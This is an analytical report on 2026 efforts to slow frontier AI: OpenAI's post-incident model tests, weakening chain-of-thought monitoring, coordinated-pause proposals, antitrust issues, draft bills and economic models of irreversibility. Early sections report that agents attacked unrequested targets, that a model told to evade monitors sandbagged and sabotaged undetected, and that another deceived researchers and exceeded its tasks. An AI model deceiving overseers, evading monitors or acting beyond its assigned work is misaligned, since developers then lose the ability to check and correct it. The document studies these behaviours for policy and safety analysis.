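The first row is the most relevant, because OpenAI based that test on the Hugging Face incident and ran Sol without the safeguards its customers get. The fall from 48% to zero is far too large to be chance. But after the incident OpenAI had stepped up training against exactly this behaviour, rewarding models for stopping safely when they couldn't finish a task. The result may show that Astra learned to avoid this behaviour without showing how it would act in a situation nobody had anticipated. OpenAI also acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits what the results can establish.

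A score of 0% also does not mean that the true rate is zero. If an agent breaks the rules once in a thousand attempts, a test with 300 attempts has a 74% chance of showing no violation. But with 1,200 agents, as in July, there is a 70% chance that at least one breaks the rules, and it may then share what it finds with the rest.

The second and third rows suggest that safeguards around a model can matter almost as much as the model. Adding a reviewer to Sol prevented about 80% of its misbehaviour, while replacing Sol with Astra prevented about 89%. OpenAI found that the same reviewing system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in July, but it wasn't running at the time.

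However, OpenAI admits in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. Because Astra was following instructions, these tests are not evidence that it hides things unprompted. OpenAI hadn't seen it conceal reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and thought it would still struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require.

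Still, they weaken some of the good news. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This could be because Astra behaves better or because its misbehaviour is harder to see. The first row of the table is less open to this doubt, since attacking the wrong target is an action and not only a thought.

### The argument of *An Alien Mind*

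Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind*, which explains why OpenAI has relied so heavily on reading models' reasoning. The company rewards a model for the results of its reasoning and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so training gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad intention in its reasoning.

Pachocki gives three reasons why this method is getting weaker. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. And as the first stage of training improves, they can do more without writing out any reasoning. He hopes that monitors with direct access to a model's internal activity will help, but expects that confidence in monitoring will increasingly limit how fast AI can advance.

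But he also thinks people will need powerful, aligned AI to protect infrastructure, stop rogue agents and invent new defences, and that they have only a "narrow window" to use the best models to secure critical systems. He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could then enforce.

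If developers are losing their best way to check whether a model is aligned, they must either spend more time on each new model or accept more risk.

The claim about defence is harder to reconcile with slowing down. Defenders need models that are strong relative to attackers' models, so the strength they need depends on what everyone else builds. If all the leading developers slow down, defenders have longer to repair software with their existing models before attackers get better ones. If only one slows down, its customers may end up defending themselves with weaker AI than their attackers use. Pachocki's position is therefore consistent if others slow down too, which is why he wants governments to prioritise international coordination. It is much less useful as guidance for a company whose rivals refuse to slow down.

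Poor monitoring also weakens the case for defending with stronger models. A model that protects a power grid needs extensive access to it, which is safe to grant only with good reason to trust the model. If each stronger generation is harder to check, at some point a more capable defender may add more danger than it removes. Pachocki partly recognises this by insisting that defensive AI has to be aligned, but doesn't say how anyone would know when that point had come.

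His account of OpenAI's own strategy contains a similar tension. The company is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, although he doesn't think the field should collectively accelerate the research greatly. This is coherent for someone in a stag hunt who doubts that the others will wait. But a rival that judges OpenAI by its research rather than by its chief scientist's essays has good reason not to slow down.

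### Did OpenAI show that a company can stop alone?

OpenAI stopped work without an agreement that its rivals would do the same, even though it faced strong competition from Anthropic and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It also had no clear technical lead. In OpenAI's own launch figures, Astra scored 61.2 on a broad index of ability, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7, though Astra led on many individual tests.

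OpenAI nevertheless released Astra and, later in September, two more GPT-6 models. No rival drove it out of the market while it waited. This counts against Tan's assumption that a player who waits gets nothing. It also shows that the claim "we can't stop unless everyone does" is false for stops this short.

The opposite reading rests on how little OpenAI stopped. The training pause on models meant for release lasted two weeks, and Altman told customers that OpenAI still expected to ship "great new models soon", with the delay affecting only "further-out releases". Fortune reported that in mid-August the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since at least January 2025, so the company's overall research had hardly stopped. A developer can survive losing two weeks of training much more easily than losing a year. OpenAI made a greater sacrifice by keeping its largest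 run on hold for longer, but that would affect only later models.

OpenAI's next steps make the August pause look less like a gesture. In September it suspended work on its strongest model, and it also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks during internal tests. The tests caught these faults, and this time OpenAI gave up its release date. But the faults also showed that Astra's good results a few weeks earlier were a poor guide to how its successor would behave.

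By 19 November OpenAI had released two versions of GPT-6.2. By cancelling GPT-6.1, it had lost one product and, at most, several weeks with a stronger model to sell. That loss matters to a company in a close race, but OpenAI would lose far more in a pause if the next model had the same faults and nobody knew how to remove them.

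## The 2026 campaign to slow frontier AI together

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 delayed its planned model releases by two weeks. A year's pause would set a developer back far more, and most of the leading companies' statements about longer pauses are conditional on what their rivals do. During 2026 their employees, and then their chief executives, tried to turn these separate promises into a joint one.

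### Promises that depend on rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, though it promised to keep its safeguards stricter than that developer's. If every company had such a policy, the others could all lower their safeguards towards those of the most careless one.

Anthropic's promises became more conditional too. It had promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but dropped that promise when it revised its scaling policy in February 2026. On 4 June it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a global pause mechanism, as Axios noted. Anthropic expected that it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if there were a way to verify that other leading developers were doing the same.

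Lawfare stressed how unusual it is for a market leader to say publicly that it is prepared to halt its most lucrative products. If every developer made the same offer, they would all be keeping their word whether they all paused or none did, because if none paused, nobody's condition would have been met. These are the two equilibria of the stag hunt, and the offers alone don't move anyone from one to the other. They do make the next step clearer, since a company that has asked for proof can hardly object to a proposal for supplying it.

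*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, described four ways for developers to pause together when tests find a dangerous ability. In the loosest version, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. Developers could also agree beforehand to pause under certain conditions, or share one auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails its tests. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause. American developers were still close to the loosest version at the end of 2026.

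### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, their only request was that the US government support international work on the technical methods and institutions that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

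According to Fortune (2026), the signatories were asking for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and didn't specify a speed, date or danger level at which someone should. This helps explain how people with quite different views could sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming explosion in AI abilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival depended on slowing the race. Other signatories may have wanted only an emergency option that they expected never to use.

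The first day's list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy in *Pacing the Frontier* by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191, Meta 62 and all other companies 18. Google has many times more staff than Anthropic, so a much smaller share of its workforce signed. The total soon passed 1,200.

The signatories included Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown seven weeks later, which shows that a company's position may not reflect its scientists' views. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Executives probably won't help write a letter that requires much of them, but such a letter may influence Washington more than a protest against them would.

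An employee risked little by signing, especially if the chief executive had signed too, and would give up much more by resigning. Several senior people left OpenAI that summer. If they left over the pace of development, their departures would be stronger evidence of alarm than the signatures, but people also leave jobs for ordinary reasons.

Days before the employees' letter, Nvidia and Microsoft led nearly every major technology company in urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. OpenAI signed their letter after a short delay, but Anthropic did not. It is possible to support both letters, but each powerful open-weight model reduces what a pacing mechanism can control.

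### Amodei's three steps

Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. In September 2026, he wrote that studying their alignment was therefore like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, and he called them an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He thought researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability.

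This is a good reply to anyone who wanted the 2023 pause for alignment research, but a weaker one to the Future of Life Institute, which also wanted time to write shared safety rules and set up independent auditors. Neither task needed a model capable of deception, and companies and governments were still working on both three years later.

Two developments had changed Amodei's mind about slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. And in the Hugging Face incident, agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

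He proposed that each frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, which it could do without anyone else's agreement.

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor with roughly an employee's access. ABC News reported that the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei wanted them mainly to make promises about pacing verifiable, the condition Anthropic had attached to its offer in June.

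He cites banking as a precedent, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But bank supervisors act for a regulator that can order changes, while a group like METR is there by invitation. Access also has to lead to findings that outsiders can use. METR may have learned a great deal from its October assessment of Anthropic, but a rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic learned much less because of the redactions.

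### What the other chief executives endorsed

Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed the direction of Amodei's essay within hours, but only Altman's company, OpenAI, is known to have matched the essay's firm commitment to give outside evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI had made that promise by 16 September, and ABC News named no other developer that had.

Altman said that pacing didn't mean stopping and that progress would stay rapid. But he wrote that it should be "slower than it otherwise could be", because safety work has significant costs. Almost any pace would meet that standard. If better tools doubled a company's speed and extra monitoring cancelled a tenth of the gain, the company would be moving slower than it could have, but still much faster than the year before.

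OpenAI had promised to go further a few days before Amodei's essay. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would press for compatible international ways of deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", and would work with other developers whether or not the government helped.

Musk's support was harder to interpret because he had signed the 2023 letter and then announced a new AI company four months later. Hassabis expressed support but did not commit Google to anything specific, and Zuckerberg did not express support.

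### China, self-interest and the cost of slowing

Scott Bessent objected that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, but that applied only to the United States pausing on its own. The Trump administration did not treat cooperation with China as hopeless. In September, around the time of a state visit, it took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, although a hotline can't verify a slowdown.

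Critics in China called the slowdown campaign a "Cold War tactic", and Amodei's proposals give that charge some support. He wants to coordinate with China while keeping American export controls on chips, and he assured readers that pacing needn't sacrifice the United States' lead. That assurance may help in Washington, but it gives China's government a reason to refuse, since agreeing would mean staying behind. China might accept only an agreement that offered it something in return, such as access to chips or a share of the benefits, and many American supporters of pacing would oppose that.

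The economic case against slowing down doesn't depend on China. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the value of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI by July, so a sudden halt could hurt pension savers as well as AI companies. This is a stronger objection to a long, unexpected pause than to a modest slowdown that investors expect.

David Sacks suspected that Anthropic wanted rules its smaller competitors couldn't afford. Rivals also had reason for suspicion, since a company near the front gains if everyone else slows down. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, noted that Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic sold shares to the public. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the share price rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors evidently didn't expect the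 measures to harm the company much, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of anything beyond that.

Some of Amodei's requests would be odd for a company seeking protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him opposing any weakening of developers' liability for harm, even for a developer that follows every rule. Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws than the federal government in most areas. Differing state laws do burden small companies most, so this doesn't fully answer Sacks's objection. But a company that wanted rules mainly for protection would normally ask for immunity in return for obeying them.

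### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

American competition law generally forbids competitors to agree to make less of a product, though a company may decide to do so by itself. Good motives are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that it had to ban competitive bidding to keep buildings safe. The subscribers would still have to show that an agreement existed, and several executives praising the same essay is far from an agreement. Even so, the suit could discourage the conversations needed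 to reach a real one.

Antitrust law is a particular problem in a stag hunt, where waiting depends on trust. The easiest way for companies to build trust is to tell one another their plans and make promises, but an antitrust lawyer would advise them not to. Lawfare argued that uncertainty about the law already discourages cooperation on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause.

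Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work needn't wait for one. Both may be right about different kinds of work. Companies can probably share a method for detecting deception without much legal risk, but agreeing on a common date for the next generation of models would be far riskier. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

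Embedded evaluators can partly get around the problem. If each company makes its own public commitment and an outside group confirms that the company is keeping it, rivals can gain confidence without negotiating with one another. This works better for safety practices than for a pause, because the first company to pause must still act without knowing whether others will follow.

### The White House accord

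On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new official term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia signed for the companies.

They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of protection:

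1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

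The layers address some real failures. Before the Hugging Face break-in, an auditor might have noticed that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its tests, and a board committee might have asked why nobody had acted on employees' warnings. The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it also applies to models that a company never releases.

But the four layers don't limit how quickly a company may advance, or require it to stop if an auditor finds something alarming. That presumably made it easier for Zuckerberg, who opposed a coordinated slowdown, to sign. The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

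Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The signatories mentioned that laws might eventually follow, which let Amodei treat the accord as a first step towards regulation and Sacks as a substitute for it.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, eleven days after customers sued four of them over an alleged agreement. Trump's involvement may make federal prosecution less likely, but a president can't exempt companies from private antitrust suits by signing an accord with them.

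On the same day, OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make its AI more independent, including a personal assistant. Reuters reported that Anthropic, in its leaked share prospectus, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while laying out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

### Bills that would let the government block a model

Congress had three major proposals before it by 4 December, but none had become law. Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

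| Proposal | Distinctive provisions |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside companies, developers are liable for models' unintended harm to others, and the government may limit how fast capabilities grow |

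The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving the government control over the pace of development. Its evaluators would work for the state, so unlike METR, they would not need a company's permission to stay. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement resembles drug licensing, but a rule that applied only at release would do little about a model a company kept for its own research.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they wouldn't begin until the middle of 2028. Amodei feared that a swarm able to take over the internet could emerge earlier, between March and September 2027. In his earlier *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

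A regulator able to block models would also have to decide which ones are too dangerous. The government gave no details of its concern in the export order that took Fable 5 off the market in June. Amodei wants a clearly defined procedure that prevents arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have the power to block models, but thinks disputes over judgement are unavoidable because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. Lifland expects the power to cause many problems, but thinks it would still be better than trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

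### The second essay

Amodei's essay of 30 November turned the general plan into an outline for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. The law would require embedded evaluators. The government could block training or deployment when a model's abilities passed certain levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

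The most original proposal was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company that trained a significantly more capable model couldn't use it to improve the abilities of future frontier models for 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from running away. The rule gives people time to study a model before it is used to develop its successor, while still letting the company sell the model or use it for other work.

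Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It had also put off its next big training run by at least six weeks, partly to improve its alignment work. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

These steps fit what Amodei calls the race to the top. He argues that a company can spread good practice by adopting it first, because recruits and customers will then ask other companies for it. He tells new employees to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. The embedded evaluators are some evidence for this, since OpenAI promised them within four days of Anthropic doing so. Evaluators don't slow a company much, though, and a harder test is whether rivals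 will copy a rule that does.

Mowshowitz objects that by competing at the frontier, Anthropic also draws others into a race to build superintelligence, and that even its best practices are far from adequate. Amodei agrees that leading speeds up the field, but thinks it also gives a company more influence over its rivals. If he is right, the strategy is worthwhile only if the safety practices that others copy reduce risk more than the extra speed increases it, and nobody has measured either effect.

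### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project estimated the effects with its model of how AI progress might speed up as AI takes over research. Lifland published the results the day after Amodei's essay. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) then used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
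|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

Lifland's estimated delays are medians, and the range of possible values is wide. He assumed that a 60 to 90 day rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, which he called generous. Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a developer might avoid it by advancing in small steps. The 14-day figures are based on a wait that continues throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has so far promised only an experiment. Both sets of estimates come from one model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

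The delays are fairly short because researchers keep working during a wait, with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Suppose a company would otherwise produce a new model every 60 days, and each one makes its research 20% faster than the last. During a 60-day wait, researchers using the older model do work that would take 50 days with the new one. They then need another 10 days with the new model to finish its successor. Over six models, which would take about a year without the rule, the delays add up to 60 days. A 14-day wait would delay each model by a little over 2 days, or 14 days in all.

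If each model instead made research 50% faster, the 60-day wait would delay development by 20 days per model, or 120 days over six models. The rule therefore slows development most when AI contributes most to its own improvement, which is when Amodei thinks a limit matters most. This is an advantage over a fixed delay to one training run.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) made a simpler estimate of what the 14-day wait could achieve. If six more generations separate today's models from one that nobody can stop, and no progress happens during the waits, Anthropic would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. Häggström meant this as an optimistic figure, and any research during the waits would lower it.

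Anthropic's six-week delay to training has a much smaller effect. In Lifland's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The company's research didn't stop, so it can presumably use the weeks to improve its methods and then train a better model. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei was describing the effect on a company in a close race, and losing six weeks can hurt that company while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives.

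Even short delays might be worthwhile. If AI were going to end all deaths, about 10 million people would die because of a two-month delay, but the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by about an eighth of a percentage point. The waiting period might do that by giving researchers time to learn from each model before it helps build the next one. However, the delay estimates measure only the time gained, not how well anyone would use it.

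### A pause, and a deal with China

Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would gain less. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining even one year would require waiting nearly six months after each model. Amodei's law could produce a larger delay because it would let an agency lengthen the wait and block unsafe models, but only if officials used those powers against companies that might be close to a breakthrough.

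The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long alignment will take. Lifland doubts that another year or two of research, even with AI's help, will be enough to know with high confidence how to align superintelligence. Lifland therefore wants an American pause followed by a deal with China, because the American lead is too short for years of slower development.

Amodei rejects a pause but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He wants talks with China, but Lifland observes that the second essay rarely mentions them and seems to assume that a domestic slowdown can make the risk very small. Amodei also supports three bills to tighten controls on chips. These could extend the American lead, leaving more time for caution, but could also make China less willing to agree to anything.

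They also disagree about what a domestic law should limit. Lifland would cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, while Amodei would block models whose abilities exceed what their safeguards can handle. An inspector can measure computing power without having to judge whether a model is safe. But a cap slows harmless research along with dangerous research, and better methods let a company do more with the same computing power.

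Häggström argues that nobody has to wait for an agreement, and that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. In late November people debated SURA (Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness), a proposal that developers and their employees act this way. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote against it, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin criticised his argument.

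How much a lone stop would achieve depends on how rivals and Congress respond. If Anthropic stopped and OpenAI and Google continued at the same speed, the world might gain only a few months and lose one of the more cautious developers. If a sudden stop by a company worth around a trillion dollars persuaded Congress to act, the world could gain years. The moral argument also depends on whether a company believes it is on course to destroy the world. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, so Häggström's principle wouldn't require him to stop.

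### Releases during the campaign

The companies kept releasing models throughout the autumn. On 18 November, Google, whose head of AI had backed Amodei's direction, introduced its fourth model in seven weeks, as noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Those seven weeks began at about the time Pichai signed the White House accord. By mid-November, Anthropic and OpenAI were also selling stronger models than when Amodei published his first essay, and Meta had introduced its most capable models in October.

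Counting releases is a crude way to measure the pace of development. Gemini 4 Neon ranked third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and appealed to programmers mainly because it did similar work at about half the cost per task. A cheaper model that doesn't advance the frontier is compatible with everything Amodei proposed. Google also limited the more capable Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users when it released the model in late October, which is what a cautious release might look like.

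The releases show that endorsing a slowdown had not yet forced any company to stop competing for customers, but not whether the companies were advancing more slowly than they would have without the campaign. To establish that, someone would need regular access to the companies' internal research and would have to publish enough of their findings for rivals to believe them. If METR was right that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed within a year, a delay of two or three days would be invisible.

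## Why reversibility bears on whether to wait

A developer that could always reverse a bad deployment would have little reason to delay, because it could launch, see what went wrong and stop. Waiting makes more sense if nobody can undo the deployment and somebody will learn something useful in the meantime. In the 1970s, economists studying decisions about wild land worked out how these two conditions combine.

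### What an open choice is worth

A government can put off clearing a forest until next year, but it can't get the old forest back after clearing it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify restricting an activity, and Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year. Fisher and Hanemann (1986) later explained, in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, that anyone who ignores the chance of learning more about the land's value will understate the case for preserving it. Economists use the term "option value" for the extra value of keeping the choice open. It matters even to someone who doesn't dislike risk and cares only about the average result.

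Suppose deploying an AI system brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that the system is harmful, and a harmful system does damage of 80 in the second period if it is still deployed. Suppose also that people learn whether it is harmful after one period, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

| Choice | Result if safe (80%) | Result if harmful (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
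| Wait one period, then decide | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Deploy now, with no way back | 20 | −60 | 4 |
| Deploy now, withdraw if harmful | 20 | 10 | 18 |

If the developer cannot withdraw the system, waiting is worth 8, deploying now is worth 4 and never deploying is worth 0. A comparison that left out waiting would favour deploying now. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of guidance on cost-benefit analysis, measures the value of delay as the difference between waiting and the better of the other two options, which here is 4. But if the developer can withdraw the system, deploying now is worth 18 and waiting is a mistake.

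If withdrawal works with probability *r*, deploying now is worth 4 + 14*r*, because a successful withdrawal avoids a net loss of 70 in the one case in five where the system is harmful. Deploying now is therefore better than waiting if *r* is more than 2/7, or about 29%. With these numbers, deploying now can be justified even if withdrawal fails more often than it works.

The answer changes again if only deployment can reveal the harm. A developer that waits then knows no more in the second period than in the first. Deploying in the second period would lose 6 on average, so the developer never deploys, and waiting is worth 0. Even a permanent deployment in the first period would be better, since it is worth 4.

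### The case for adopting slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a technology that spreads through a whole economy. In the model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, such as spreading disinformation or helping with cyberattacks. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random date, and from then on every sector using the technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become.

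Most sectors would then want to switch back, but each has some chance of being stuck. Acemoglu and Lensman don't model why a sector gets stuck, but they give the example of schools that can't get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that the chatbots harm learning. A sector that hasn't adopted the technology can't be stuck with it, so every sector that waits can still choose whether to adopt it.

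Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. Sectors should therefore adopt the technology one after another, starting with those where the damage would be smallest. A sector should switch when its extra output is worth more than the expected damage, which is the chance that disaster strikes at that moment, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times the damage if it can't.

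In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) tried this with numbers. They assumed a 20% chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average if it was coming. Half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it, with damage of one to five times their output. The old technology grew by 2% a year and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%. Full adoption took about 40 years at the slower growth rate and almost 60 at the faster one. Putting the same numbers into their formula gives the path below.

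| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance of one | Sectors that should have adopted, at 2.6% growth | At 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

Surprisingly, a better technology should spread more slowly after the first couple of decades. One reason is that the damage grows along with the technology. At the 4% discount rate used here, an annual loss that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of about 71 times the first year's loss, or 500 times if it grows by 3.8%. The other reason is that most of a fast-growing technology's benefits lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years gives up only a small part of them.

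The argument that faster progress favours slower adoption depends on damage being large and rising in step with capability. If more capable AI also made its own misuse easier to contain, faster progress could favour faster adoption. The calculation also works only if growth stays below the discount rate. Someone who expects AI to make the economy grow by 20% a year can't use this table, although the dispute is about roughly that kind of AI.

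Firms in the model adopt too early, even without pressure from rivals, because they count only the damage they themselves would suffer. In one of the 2023 illustrations, a sector would do damage worth four times its output, but a firm in it counts only twice output. At 2.6% growth, the firm would adopt after about 29 years but should wait about 40.

Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. AI that spreads disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, so the company might be among the first to use it. A single tax on all users can't correct that order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes set separately for each sector, or a ban on use in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Setting separate taxes would require a regulator to know a great deal about damage that hasn't happened yet, whereas a temporary ban would only require it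 to identify the most dangerous sectors.

### Learning by use

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, accepts the logic but disputes the assumption about how people learn of the danger. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn whether the technology is dangerous as time passes, even if no one uses it. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Gans assumes instead that people discover the harm only by using the technology, and that wider use makes them more likely to notice it.

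Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, does damage of 30 in each. If half the economy uses a harmful AI in the first period, there is a 50% chance that somebody detects the harm by the second period. The table shows how much of the economy should adopt AI in the first period.

| Situation | 30% chance of harm | 35% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| No way to learn | All | None |
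| Learning by use, reversible | All | All |
| Learning by use, irreversible | 58% | 46% |

If the chance of harm is 35%, using AI everywhere loses 0.5 on average in the first period. But if people can reverse the decision, accepting that loss to learn whether AI is harmful is worthwhile, because there is a 65% chance of gaining 10 in the second period. The expected total is 6, compared with 0 for never adopting. Full adoption reveals any harm soonest, so even a regulator worried about harm has a reason to move quickly.

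If nobody can reverse adoption, learning by use moves both optimists and pessimists towards partial adoption. An optimist who would otherwise have adopted AI everywhere should keep it out of some of the economy. A mild pessimist who would otherwise have refused it should try it in a little under half of the economy, but with these numbers someone who puts the chance of harm at 40% should still refuse.

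The two models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about whether anyone can discover the harm without using the technology. In the first example, changing that assumption alone reduced the value of waiting from 8 to 0. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work from Economic Policy, states that the case for a pause is a case for learning about harms during it.

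Neither assumption fits every harm. A developer can test before release whether a model knows how to make a nerve agent, but laboratory tests can't show how chatbots will affect the job market or how children learn, because that depends on how millions of people respond. Acemoglu and Lensman say their assumption is reasonable because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. In an earlier version of their paper, they accepted that early use might speed up learning and suggested that experiments in a few sectors could be worthwhile.

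A regulator can't delay release to study one kind of harm and allow release to study the other when both come from the same model. For example, releasing a model to learn how it affects schools also makes it available to people who would use it to break into a bank.

### Harm that withdrawal doesn't prevent

Gans was mainly thinking of harms with precedents, such as lost jobs and misinformation. Transformative AI could do far more damage, so withdrawal would have to be more reliable. In the first example, where the damage was 80, deploying now beat waiting only if withdrawal had more than a 29% chance of working. That threshold would rise to 94% if the damage were 800, and to 99.4% if it were 8,000. Extinction has no obvious number, but it would be far above 8,000.

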